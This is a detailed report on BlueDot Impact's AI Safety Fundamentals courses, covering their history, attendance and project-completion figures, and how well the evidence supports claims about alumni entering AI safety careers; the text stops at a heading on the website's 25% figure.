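# BlueDot Impact's evaluations of its AI Safety Fundamentals courses

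## The courses and the reports about them

AI Safety Fundamentals is a series of free online courses about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Participants read a few papers and articles each week, then discuss them by video call in cohorts of about five to eight people with a facilitator. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, started the series in 2021, and the nonprofit BlueDot Impact took it over in 2022. The organisers hoped from the start that participants would go on to work in AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2021 they have published figures relevant to whether this happens.

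### From reading group to nonprofit

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a reading group that discussed papers and blog posts. Newcomers lacked the background to follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members had to explain the same basic concepts repeatedly. It was also unclear whether the group required any knowledge of machine learning. Beginners elsewhere had little guidance beyond the usual advice to read the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a conversation. The forum had no reading order for beginners, who had no way to tell important posts from half-baked ones. Conversations took up researchers' time and put off anyone who was afraid of asking a basic question.

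In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a Cambridge PhD student working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. The plan was for something modest, like an onboarding course for the reading group.

The trial ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world took part, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, led the other. Over seven weeks, they tested the readings and prepared the participants to lead their own cohorts.

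Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and in late May 2021 Erwan opened applications to anyone online. He expected about 50 applications and received around 260 (his write-up gives both 258 and 268). The organisers accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. From mid-July, the cohorts met for seven weekly 90-minute discussions, each with about two hours of reading beforehand. Participants could then do an optional project of about ten hours over four weeks. Those more interested in policy had different readings for the last three discussions. The reading group had had trouble with mixed levels, so the organisers ranked everyone by career stage and by knowledge of AI safety and machine learning, and grouped people of similar rank.

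Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer who had left his job to do safety research, began running the AI safety courses that year. He later recalled in his college magazine that he had meant to continue his research alongside them, but demand grew sharply and the courses took over (Bernardi, 2023). He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. They wanted an organisation that only ran courses, which by then included one on alternative proteins.

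BlueDot Impact has grown a good deal since then. In late November 2026, its *About us* page said that it had trained more than 10,000 people, employed 20 staff and raised $71 million, and that it planned to reach 50 staff within a year. It now also makes grants and runs in-person programmes. The AI Safety Fundamentals name has mostly gone, because BlueDot Impact merged the separate course websites into its own.

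### A participant's week

The longer courses of 2024 had two phases. In the learning phase, which lasted about eight weeks, BlueDot Impact expected participants to spend two to three hours on readings and exercises each week and then join a two-hour session with their cohort. There were no lectures. A participant might research a case study beforehand, explain it to another participant and then argue over its merits with the whole group. The alignment course of March 2024 also had people role-play a scenario involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and try to break real AI models (Jones, 2024, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). Much of the published detail comes from Adam Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot.

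In 2021, facilitators could attend a single one-hour workshop. By 2024, they had two weeks of training, and BlueDot Impact had begun to employ Teaching Fellows, who each led several cohorts and had to pass a mock discussion to be hired.

In the project phase, the same participants spent about four weeks on a project of their own and reported to a cohort each week. BlueDot wanted new work that others could use, and told participants that it would not be excited by someone following a tutorial or writing an application for another course. Under the March 2024 rule, described in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024), participants could earn a certificate without a project if they attended almost all the learning-phase sessions. Those who attended only most of them also had to submit a project of at least moderate quality.

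BlueDot staff considered charging for the courses. When they asked people what they would pay, some named a maximum of $85, while others said they would distrust any course under $500. Several promising candidates, especially civil servants and students, said a fee would keep them out. The courses stayed free and were funded by grants.

The courses have since become shorter. By mid-2026 BlueDot Impact offered most of them over either five days, at about five hours a day, or five weeks, at about five hours a week. The technical project had become a separate 30-hour course with weekly mentoring from an expert. The attendance and project figures from 2024, the most detailed BlueDot has published, therefore come from a longer course than the one most people take now.

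### How the courses should lead to careers

In its impact report for 2023, BlueDot Impact set out a three-step theory of change, which is an account of how an activity should bring about its goal.

The first step is to find people who could do a great deal of good in the field. BlueDot says it made the courses part-time for this reason, because it expects the most able candidates to have demanding jobs already. The second step is to motivate and equip them. Participants weigh the arguments for taking a risk seriously, learn ways to assess it and get an overview of who is working on what. The cohort helps partly because people are more likely to do the reading if others expect them to discuss it. The third step is to connect them to opportunities. Participants consider at the end of the course what they might do next, and BlueDot passes the names of promising participants to recruiters at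 partner organisations.

BlueDot accepts in the same report that a course's impact depends on the last step, what its alumni go on to do. In 2021, Erwan had also counted it as a benefit that more people in effective altruism would understand AI risk, whatever careers they chose, and that the organisers would learn how to run such a programme. The later theory's claim is more demanding and easier to check.

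Until 2023, BlueDot did not track whether participants did the readings, and its attendance records were incomplete. That year it built its own course website and a video-call system that logged who attended.

### The evaluation documents

Most of the published evidence comes from five pieces of work:

- Late 2021: Erwan's retrospective on the summer 2021 programme. He wanted to be open about how EA Cambridge judged its own work and to help others who planned similar courses. He was also recruiting for the next round.
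- 19 March 2024, by the index of BlueDot Impact's *Blog*: the impact report for 2023, again by Erwan. It covers a year with courses on alignment, governance and pandemics, and compares the state of the organisation in January with its state in December in order to demonstrate progress.
- 20 May 2024: Erwan's follow-up of the 2022 intake, the 342 people who had received an offer of a place on that year's alignment course. He compared how many worked on AI safety when they applied with how many did so about two years later.
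- 2 July 2024: a retrospective by Jones on the alignment course that began in March 2024. Besides the parts on curriculum and systems there is one on admissions, Jones (2024), *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. In the introduction to the set, BlueDot Impact explained that staff had written it mainly for themselves, but listed possible funders among the other readers it might interest.
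- 30 October 2024: a review of the next run, which lasted from June to October. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, was plain about his purpose, which was to improve later rounds and not to quantify the impact of this one.

BlueDot staff wrote all of the reports. The risk of bias from this seems fairly small in the two retrospectives by Jones. He was looking for faults and reported plenty that someone writing mainly to impress would have left out, such as a software bug that removed people from the March course who should have stayed on it, and paid advertisements that had not brought in any strong participants. He also judged that the June course did an "okay, but not excellent" job of motivating people and building their skills.

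The follow-up of the 2022 intake needs more careful reading. In it, Erwan makes a claim about how many careers were changed by a course that he and Bernardi had run. He published it three weeks before BlueDot's case for support for 2024 to 2026, when the organisation was looking for money. The claim may still be right, but it rests on BlueDot's judgements about its own alumni, and no outsider repeated them.

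The reports also number, date and describe the courses inconsistently, so anyone comparing them has to work out which course is which. Erwan called the 2022 run the "third round" in his 2021 retrospective and the "second iteration" in the follow-up, presumably because he left the ten-person trial out of the later count. One of Jones's retrospectives lists the early 2023 alignment course under February, and another lists it under March. BlueDot Impact described that course as the first in which it had tried projects, although participants in summer 2021 had done them too. The organisation dates its first AI safety course to 2022 in the timeline on its site.

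The headcounts are also hard to reconcile. In the impact report, BlueDot said that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. Its timeline lists 400 participants on the 2022 course and 900 people trained in 2023, which don't easily fit that total whether they are yearly figures or running totals. Part of the discrepancy is probably due to inconsistent terms. A participant is anyone offered a place, a graduate is someone who finished, and "trained" could mean either.

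### Outputs, outcomes and effects

Suppose a software engineer called Ruth joins a cohort, attends seven of the eight discussions and hands in a project. Her attendance and project are outputs, which a course can count while it is running. Two years later, Ruth works full-time at an AI safety research group. Her job is an outcome, which is something true of a participant after the course, whatever caused it.

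The course affected Ruth's career only if her career would have gone differently without it. If she had already read most of the papers and was about to apply for the same job, the course had no effect on her career. If she would have entered the field anyway but a year later, the effect is an extra year of work in the field. If she would have stayed in her old job for good, the effect is all of her work in the field.

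The counterfactual is what would have happened to Ruth without the course. Nobody can observe it, because she took the course, so any figure for the course's effect depends on an estimate. Evaluators can ask her what she would have done, or look up what she said about her plans when she applied. Erwan used both kinds of evidence for the 2022 intake. A stronger method would be to offer places by lottery to equally good applicants and track what happened to those who didn't get one.

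Even outcomes take years to show up, too late for someone who has to redesign a course by next month. Jones therefore used proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for what matters. For the June 2024 course, he assumed that higher attendance, better ratings for the readings, and more and better projects were all improvements, other things being equal. He considered them weak measures of impact. In his review of admissions, he called the signs he used to identify strong and engaged participants "highly lossy proxies for impact" and gave examples of people they missed. One worked in national security and did an interesting project but could not share it. A few held senior posts in governments or think tanks and skipped the project because they had more important safety work to do. Some people also looked less engaged than they were in the attendance figures because they met their facilitator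 one-to-one instead of attending the project sessions.

Selection effects can make results for groups misleading. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who got a place or who answered the questions, rather than from the course. Professionals attended the March 2024 course more regularly than undergraduates did, and Jones suggested as one explanation that professionals who sign up for an online course may be more serious than the average undergraduate. The same problem affects career figures on a larger scale. BlueDot looks for applicants who already have some idea of how they would contribute to AI safety, and such people would enter the field more often than others even if the course taught them nothing.

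Surveys also introduce a selection effect. Of the 168 participants in the summer 2021 programme, 83 had returned the feedback form by mid-November. People who stopped attending after two weeks had little reason to fill it in, so the average answer is probably somewhat more favourable than the average participant's opinion.

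## Completion, and how the courses were changed to raise it

Between 15% and 83% of participants completed the March 2024 alignment course, depending on the definition. Jones put the drop-out rate at 17%, so 83% stayed. In his review of the curriculum, he counted 74% at the last session of the learning phase and 39% at the last project session, and 36% submitted a project. About 30% missed at most one session, which was his test for a "highly engaged" participant. The judges considered the project high-quality for 15% of participants. The certificate used another definition, since people with near-perfect attendance could qualify without a project.

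Comparing one course with another is harder still, because BlueDot changed its measures over the years. The percentages here are shares of participants.

| Course | Measure of attendance | Result | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, summer 2021 | Attended at least 75% of the discussions | 71% (about 120 of 168) | – | – |
| Alignment, 2022 | No reliable records | – | – | – |
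| Alignment, early 2023 | Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 17% | – |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | Attended the last learning session | 62% | 25% | – |
| Alignment, March 2024 | Attended the last learning session | 74% (later given as 71%) | 36% | 15% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | Attended the last learning session | 67% | 50% | 28% |

Jones described attendance in March 2024 as the highest BlueDot had seen, but he compared it only with the two 2023 courses, and the published numbers don't show an improvement since 2021. The 2021 programme had seven discussions, and 71% of participants attended at least 75% of them, which meant missing no more than one. In March 2024, only about 30% missed so few. The comparison is rough because the later course had twelve sessions and its software recorded an absence even when someone made up the session with another cohort.

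The improvement since early 2023 is more convincing, though its size is uncertain. In 2022 facilitators could report attendance on a form after each session, but BlueDot Impact says they mostly ignored it. Records were still incomplete in early 2023, so the 44% is only Jones's best estimate. The project figures aren't directly comparable either, because participants in early 2023 worked on things like career planning, whereas in 2024 BlueDot expected research or other original work. Submissions doubled even though the task had probably become harder.

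Attendance seems to have slipped from 71% in March 2024 to 67% in June. The March figure comes from Jones's October retrospective and is three points lower than the one he gave in July. He did not explain the revision. He suspected that attendance fell because a new session had lengthened the learning phase by a week. His March data count against this, because attendance dropped by only one point between the last two learning sessions. In July he had cited that small drop as a sign that one session more or less made little difference. The fall from March to June may be chance, since a four-point gap could easily arise that way with 300 people in each intake. The rise in project submissions, from 36% to 50%, is too large to attribute to chance.

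### How good the projects were

Judges rated 42% of the March projects and 56% of the June projects as high-quality. Since 36% of participants submitted a project in March and 50% did in June, the share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%. If the judges had rated only 42% of the June projects as high-quality, that share would have risen to 21%, so roughly half of the increase came from more people submitting and half from better ratings.

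A project counted as high-quality if it was new work that was well communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. The June judges scored each project from one to five on communication, relevance and research quality, and BlueDot Impact counted research quality double in the total. The judges also placed each project in a low, moderate or high category.

The judges changed between the two rounds. BlueDot had previously relied on its staff, some facilitators and various contacts. For June it advertised for judges and had applicants assess a sample project. The new judges may have marked more generously, which would explain some of the rise in quality. Jones's impression of the June participants was more modest than the 56% suggests. He thought their writing was slightly better than in March, and that most had gone from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research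 ideas from bad ones.

### Keeping cohorts alive

When people leave a discussion course, the sessions also get worse for those who stay. In 2021 a few cohorts lost almost all their members while others thrived, and Erwan decided to move the remaining members sooner in future. The attendance system BlueDot built in 2023 made this practical because it let staff see which cohorts were shrinking, disband them and place their members in fuller ones.

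Disbanding cohorts in June 2024 separated people who had got to know each other and forced some of them to change their weekly meeting time. In one case BlueDot gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning, which Jones thought was probably a mistake. Participants could also move to another cohort when they couldn't make their usual time. In March they made 1,052 such requests, and Jones reported that staff had to handle 15% of them by hand. Letting people move helps busy participants keep attending, but it leaves cohorts with fewer regulars. One participant in March remembered only two or three in theirs.

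BlueDot also tried automatically removing people who had missed two sessions in a row. Jones saw no clear benefit. He would have expected absences to fall sharply by the third project session, after the software removed those who gave up at the start of the phase, but they fell by only 3%. The bug that removed the wrong people may also have left some inactive people on the course, so the trial was a poor test of the idea.

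BlueDot changed who led its discussions after struggling to find enough facilitators. In 2022 staff were sending last-minute messages to people they knew, even though Erwan had offered facilitators an optional £800 for that year's first round. BlueDot later hired Teaching Fellows, who worked half-time to full-time on short contracts and led five to ten cohorts each. It expected the training and repeated practice to improve discussions as well. Jones found, for example, that asking how to improve a proposal usually led to a better conversation than asking what was wrong with it, and added similar prompts to the session plans. BlueDot would have to compare attendance in the fellows' and volunteers' cohorts to learn whether the fellows also kept more people on the course.

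For the June course, BlueDot Impact dropped the introductory week on machine learning and moved its essential material into week 1. The introductory week had readings and exercises but no discussion, and participants confused it with the icebreaker session held the same week. BlueDot Impact also added a new session on robustness, unlearning and control, partly so that the course would have eight sessions, like most of its other courses.

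### Making the exercises matter

The 83 people who returned the 2021 feedback form gave an average of 8.51 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the programme, 8.41 for their facilitator and 7.80 for the discussions. The exercises, which were mostly long questions to think about alone, got 5.74, the lowest score for any part of the programme. Facilitators didn't ask about the exercises, so many participants saw no reason to do them.

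By 2024 BlueDot had tied many of the exercises to the discussions, so that someone who had not researched their case study, for example, had nothing to explain to their partner in the session. Participants in March named these activities among their favourites, partly because others were relying on them to prepare. The June course added short, self-marked comprehension questions and more optional technical work.

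Problems with the course website undid some of this. In the March survey, 16% of responses included complaints about technical problems, including lost exercise answers, and answers were still disappearing in June. The later ratings are hard to compare with those from 2021 because participants in 2024 rated each reading as they went along, so those who kept going supplied more of the ratings. Core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 in March 2024, proportionally higher than the 7.48 out of 10 for readings in 2021.

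### Getting projects finished

The biggest loss of participants in March 2024 came between the learning phase and the project phase. 74% attended the last learning session, but only 54% attended the first project session. BlueDot had rearranged the cohorts between the phases so that people with similar projects could help each other, which meant participants had to get used to new people and often a new meeting time. One facilitator wrote that the old cohorts had built a bond that would have kept people more involved. The governance course that began in April kept its cohorts together, and Jones's early analysis suggested that this helped. BlueDot then did the same on the June alignment course.

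Many participants also had little idea of what a project should look like. Their most common question was whether they could see good examples, and before March 2024 BlueDot had none to show from the alignment course. It published some of the March projects, and for June it provided templates for the proposal and the final write-up. It added the write-up template because people in March had often done interesting work but explained it poorly. Facilitators also set more explicit weekly goals and checked on progress.

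Several June participants told BlueDot Impact in interviews that the proposal template had given them confidence or better ideas. One had worried that the project had to be in machine learning engineering. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so the interviews can't show whether the template helped the people most likely to give up.

Money was an obstacle for a smaller group. In March BlueDot began reimbursing project costs such as computing and software, with a median grant of £200. Most applicants said that without the grant they would have done a much weaker project or none. They had an incentive to say this because they were asking for money, but two of the prize-winning projects were funded this way.

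### Which changes worked

Fewer people left between the phases in June, and Jones thought the changes to the project phase were probably the reason, though he didn't know which ones. Everyone on the June course stayed in the same cohort and had access to the templates and the examples. The only group to compare them with was the March intake, which had none of the three, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each change.

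The two intakes may also have differed in ways unrelated to the project phase. BlueDot had revised its application form and advertising, and Jones had planned to give priority to PhD students, who had the best record on projects. In a September 2024 proposal, BlueDot acknowledged the same difficulty with an earlier change. Submissions had improved when it made projects closer to compulsory, but it had changed "a huge number of other things" at the same time.

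BlueDot could have separated these effects by, for example, giving the templates to a random half of the cohorts. It did run one randomized test in June, on whether comments from its central team improved projects. Staff had time to review only about half of the proposals, so they commented on 41 chosen at random and did not comment on the other 40. Of the proposals with comments, 78% led to a finished project, compared with 85% of those without. The share of high-quality projects was also lower with comments, at 49% compared with 60%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and BlueDot concluded that it should drop the feedback or change it substantially.

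That conclusion is reasonable given how much staff time the comments took, but the test was small. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with comments raising the submission rate by as much as 10 points or lowering it by as much as 24. All the participants also got feedback from their cohort and facilitator, so the test didn't measure the value of feedback in general.

About 81% of these proposals led to a project, but only half of all participants submitted a project. Most of those who didn't must have stopped before writing a proposal, so help offered after that stage would be too late for them.

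### The comparison with open online courses

Jones compared the March figures with completion rates for online courses in general, which he gave as 2% to 15% for eight-week courses and 1% to 8% for twelve-week courses. Both ranges are far below BlueDot's 74%.

Much of the gap probably comes from who enrols. Anyone can join a typical open course, including people who only want to look around. BlueDot's participants had applied, been selected and sent in their weekly availability. The application form alone puts off many people. Only about half of those who reached it from LinkedIn advertisements applied. If 1,000 people join an open course and 100 finish, the completion rate is 10%. If an application form had put off 800 of the 900 who didn't finish, the rate would have been 50% with the same teaching.

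The two figures also measure different things. Completing an open course usually means finishing the assessed work, and the nearest equivalent at BlueDot is submitting a project. In March, 36% did so, which is still more than double the top of Jones's range. Cohorts may well explain part of the difference, since participants often said that having to face other people kept them working, but this comparison isn't enough to determine how much.

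Jones also put attendance at university tutorials at roughly 30% to 60%. This is a fairer comparison because university students are also selected, although they can often skip a tutorial and still pass the course. By that standard, BlueDot's attendance in 2024 was good but not astonishing.

### What attendance and projects miss

Jones argued that even perfect information about graduates' careers would come too slowly, because people often need more training before they can do much in the field. He therefore used proxies, but he counted higher ratings for the readings as an improvement only if people still learned what the course set out to teach, and accepting more participants as an improvement only if the admission standard stayed the same.

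Without such conditions, a course can improve its numbers while getting worse. The project figures don't distinguish the senior officials who skipped the project for more important safety work from people who lost interest. BlueDot could raise its completion rate by turning the officials away, but it would lose some of the participants it most wants. A compulsory project might have a similar effect, since BlueDot already knew of people who had not applied because they didn't want to do a project.

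The figures can also overstate how well the course worked. Some of the June interviewees had misunderstood what it was about but stayed because they found it interesting, and they still count towards attendance. About eight weeks after people had studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, interviewers also asked them to explain it. Most gave a correct but vague account, and few could describe how the judgements change the model. These were people who had stayed on the course, so the average understanding among all participants was probably lower.

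The proxies still seem useful for comparing one round with the next. Jones's hard cases are a handful of people, while half of the June participants submitted no project. As long as the share of hard cases stays about the same, a large rise in submissions probably means the course is retaining participants better. The proxies are much less reliable for judging individuals, or for comparing a course full of officials with one full of students.

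### Shorter courses

By September 2024 BlueDot was considering whether the courses were too long. The alignment and governance courses each took about thirteen weeks, including five for the project, and they shared almost two-thirds of their content. In a proposal that month, BlueDot argued that the length discouraged applicants and made illness or work more likely to interrupt those who joined. It suggested a separate introduction that anyone could start at any time, shorter main courses and a standalone project course. BlueDot hoped that more people would finish projects if they had chosen to enrol for one, but called this speculative and warned that fewer might go on to do a project.

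BlueDot Impact's current courses, which take 25 to 40 hours each and have the technical project split off, look a lot like the proposal. But BlueDot gave a different reason when it announced a new range of courses in 2025. Staff had concluded from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024, that AI was advancing faster than their courses allowed for, and they interviewed more than 50 experts about what to teach. This explains the new subjects better than it explains the shorter length. Drop-out was probably one reason for the shorter courses, though no known statement from BlueDot confirms it.

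No completion figures for 2025 or 2026 were found, and none of the posts listed on BlueDot Impact's blog from April to November 2026 has a title that suggests it contains them. The homepage gives only a career figure, that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 training programmes, notes that this figure is given without a denominator. A completion rate would at least show what share of participants become graduates.

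Any new completion rates would also need careful reading, because splitting a course in two can raise them automatically. If 80 of 100 people finish a short course, and 24 of the 30 who go on to the project course finish that, BlueDot could report 80% completion for both. But only 24% of the people who started the short course would have completed a project, less than half the share in June 2024.

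## How many alumni entered AI safety, and how many because of the course

### What participants intended in 2021

The earliest career evidence is about intentions. On the feedback form for the summer 2021 programme, EA Cambridge asked participants how likely they now were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been beforehand. The average likelihood rose by 10.5 percentage points, from 57.5% to 68.0%. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 25.7 points for the earlier likelihood and 22.3 for the later one.

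EA Cambridge asked both questions afterwards because applicants who want a place have a reason to sound committed. A "before" figure from the application form might have been too high, which would have hidden some of the change. Asking afterwards avoids this but relies on memory, and someone who enjoyed the programme may remember having been less committed than they were.

The 10.5-point rise among the 83 people who replied is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is nearly three times the standard error even if each person's two answers were unrelated. The 85 missing replies are a bigger problem. If those 85 people didn't change their minds, the average rise for the whole intake was about 5 points. If they became 10 points less likely to enter the field, there was almost no rise overall. That is possible if many of them had dropped out because they lost interest.

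Facilitators were more cautious. The 15 who returned their own form thought that, on average, 1.5 people in their cohort were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety, which would be 30% of a cohort of five.

### The follow-up of the 2022 intake

EA Cambridge received 450 applications for the next alignment course and offered places to 342 people. Erwan's follow-up used the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans, to estimate that 18 people (5%) were already working on AI safety when they got their place. To count how many did so later, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people now worked roughly full-time on AI safety.

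Erwan put the rise from 5% to 37% in the title of his post, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). But 123 of 342 is 36%, a trivial difference that leaving a few people out of the denominator would explain. He also subtracted 18 from 123 to get 105 new entrants, which is right only if none of the 18 people already in the field had left it. If five had left, there would be 110 new entrants.

The counts are less certain than the arithmetic. Erwan didn't define AI safety work any further, so it is unclear how he classified, for example, a PhD student or someone at an AI company. Chris Clay used a similar method in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, and warned that the results were only "directional" because he had judged subjectively who worked in AI safety. He could also include only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. BlueDot had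 the advantage of a full list of its intake, but staff could still have missed people who post little online or included people who describe ordinary machine learning work as safety work.

These errors are unlikely to account for the whole rise. Even if a third of the 123 did not work on AI safety, 82 people would remain, more than four times the starting number.

### New careers and earlier ones

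Erwan divided the 105 new entrants by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they intended to do something else or hadn't planned a career. The other 85 wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for entering it.

He credited the course with bringing the 20 into the field, based on their original plans, what they had done since and their survey replies. He first wrote that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be working in AI safety, but in the conclusion he counted all of them.

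Erwan claimed that the course accelerated the 85, meaning that it helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. He didn't estimate how much sooner. Comments from 2021 participants give some idea of what this means. One said that without the programme they would have spent another year or two reading papers occasionally and less effectively. Another, who already intended to leave their job around January 2022, found that weekly time to think about AI safety made it easier to plan the exit. EA Cambridge hand-picked these comments, and reading the right papers a year earlier doesn't necessarily mean starting a job a year earlier.

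Alumni surveys also tend to overstate a programme's impact. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. It also warned that alumni's opinions about how the fellowship affected them are not a controlled estimate. Both cautions apply to BlueDot's survey, for which Erwan gave no response rate.

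### The cost of a new entrant

BlueDot Impact estimated that the 2022 course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. The cost per career depends on which careers are attributed to the course.

| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| All new entrants | 105 | £1,430 |
| Everyone who had not planned an AI safety career | 20 | £7,500 |
| Three-quarters of that group, as one reading of "most" | 15 | £10,000 |

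The £1,430 figure understates the cost of causing one AI safety career, because it counts people who would have entered the field anyway. The £7,500 figure leaves out any benefit to the 85 who already had plans.

One way to include acceleration is to count extra years of work. If the 20 each spend ten years in AI safety that they would otherwise have spent elsewhere, they add 200 years. If the other 85 each started one year earlier, they add 85 more, and the course cost about £530 per extra year. If they started only three months earlier, they add about 21 years, and the cost rises to £680. On these assumptions, the cost per extra year depends mostly on whether the 20 changed careers because of the course.

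These amounts are all small compared with a salary. If the course brought only five people into the field and accelerated nobody, it cost about £30,000 for each of them. It could therefore have been good value even if Erwan greatly overestimated its effect.

The calculation leaves out the participants' own time and whatever other organisations spent on training the same people before they found jobs. If everyone in the 2022 intake had spent 4.8 hours a week for seven weeks, as the average respondent did in 2021, the total would have been about 11,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

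### From a rise to an effect

The before-and-after figures show an effect only if several other things are true:

1. Many more people in the intake worked on AI safety in 2024 than in 2022.
2. Most of those credited to the course would not have entered the field by then without it.
3. BlueDot staff could identify these people from their plans, later actions and survey replies.
4. The course made the difference, rather than something else that happened in those two years.

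The evidence for the rise itself is fairly strong. The other claims are harder to establish, partly because AI safety was growing quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next year AI risk became a mainstream political subject and the British government set up an institute to study it. Someone with no interest in an AI safety career in January 2022 had plenty of reasons to reconsider by 2024, and people who already wanted one had more jobs to apply for.

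The participants were also a selected group, and most of the new entrants had already wanted to work in AI safety. Some applicants enter the field without taking the course. In 2024, Jones looked up a few people BlueDot had rejected for the March alignment course. He found that they had strong skills when they applied, and by then seemed to be seriously trying to enter the field or to have already succeeded. He was looking for admissions mistakes and gave no numbers, so we can't estimate from his check how often this happens.

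BlueDot could systematically run the same check on the 108 people who applied in 2022 and received no offer. They were probably weaker applicants on average, so they would probably have entered the field less often than the participants even if there had been no course. But if, say, 20% of them worked in AI safety two years later, it would be hard to attribute most of the participants' 36% to the course.

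BlueDot's strongest evidence is the career plans people wrote down before the course. These are an improvement on the 2021 survey, which relied on memory. Applicants had an incentive to sound keen, so the 20 who said they planned to do something else were probably telling the truth. Some of the 85 may have exaggerated their interest or would have abandoned their plans without the course, so it could have changed more than 20 careers.

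Still, having no career plan is weak evidence about what someone would have done without the course, and Erwan didn't say how many of the 20 had none. He also counted each career as either entirely due to the course or not due to it at all. If each of the 20 had a 30% chance of entering the field anyway, the course should get credit for about 14 careers.

A charity that recruits people into animal advocacy tries to make this kind of adjustment. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Advocacy Careers Program Achievements* (2022) describes a unit roughly equal to making a top candidate "materialize out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective animal advocacy nonprofit. The charity estimated that its online course had generated five of these units, relying from 2022 on interviews with people who had found jobs after the course. The charity is still judging its own work, but its method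 allows for partial credit.

Nobody can check whether the people who entered AI safety took the course, because there are no reliable attendance records for 2022. Erwan called the 123 "graduates", but he started from everyone who received an offer, and some of them may have left after a week or two. Good records would help only a little in showing whether the course caused people to enter the field, since keen people are more likely both to attend and to enter it.

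Many participants also took part in other programmes. In summer 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a ten-week machine learning course for mostly undergraduate students. According to Woodside, who managed it, 29% of the 63 graduates had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. If one of them later gets a safety job, both organisations could count the same career. Both courses may have been necessary for that career, but adding the organisations' claims together would still count it twice.

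### What people in the field credit

Surveys could help with this if outsiders ran them, because outsiders can ask about many influences without favouring one programme. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, asked people doing or considering work to improve the long-term future what had been important in leading them to it. That was a year before AI Safety Fundamentals began, and no later outside survey seems to measure how often people in AI safety credit the course.

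Programmes that survey their own users get answers skewed in their own favour. In a 2022 survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the greatest influence on their career and 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism, though 59% said the Centre had also influenced their plans. A survey of BlueDot's alumni would probably favour BlueDot too.

Nonlinear published interviews with AI safety researchers about how they had entered the field, and noted that the interviewees were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could affect the results. Any survey of AI safety researchers would have survivorship bias, because it would leave out everyone who took a course and then did something else. It would also depend on respondents knowing what they would have done without a course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports that Clay had publicly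 asked for someone to estimate what proportion of people would have entered the field without a fellowship, and that nobody appears to have done so.

### Designs that could show an effect

The charity Animal Advocacy Careers ran a randomized trial of a course much like BlueDot's. It randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course and turned down the rest. Six months after they applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans and career-related actions. The share of people reporting at least small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 percentage points higher in the invited group.

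The result is weaker than it sounds because more people in the control group failed to complete the second survey, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in ways unrelated to the course. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. BlueDot also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on survey replies. It thought the results were promising, but it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people had applied, which was probably too soon for most to have changed jobs. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the study, recommended a longer LinkedIn follow-up in which the person rating the profiles doesn't know who was offered the course.

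BlueDot could get some evidence of whether its course leads people into AI safety by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line. This wouldn't require rejecting anyone it would normally accept. In 2024, staff rated each application from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted applicants rated "yes" or "strong yes" and some rated "neutral", and the number of places depended on how many facilitators they had. Some neutral applicants therefore got in while others with similar applications did not. BlueDot could check two years later how many people in each group work in AI safety.

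This comparison may be biased, because staff reviewed the applications again before deciding and may have chosen the better neutral applicants. BlueDot could solve this by filling the last places by lottery. Some rejected applicants would read the free curriculum or join a later course, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. The course may do less for the strongest applicants, who are already close to entering the field, or more if they can make better use of what they learn.

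The study would have to be large. If the course brings 20 in 342 people into the field, the effect is about six percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 36%, BlueDot would need about 960 people in each group. About a quarter of the March 2024 participants, some 75 people, were neutral applicants, so BlueDot would have needed around 13 intakes of that size to reach 960. It now trains thousands of people, which makes such a study much more realistic.

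Following both groups for longer would also show whether the course brought new people into the field or helped people enter sooner. If the rejected applicants eventually catch up, the course mainly helped people enter sooner. If the gap is still there after five years, the course probably brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

### The 25% figure on BlueDot's website

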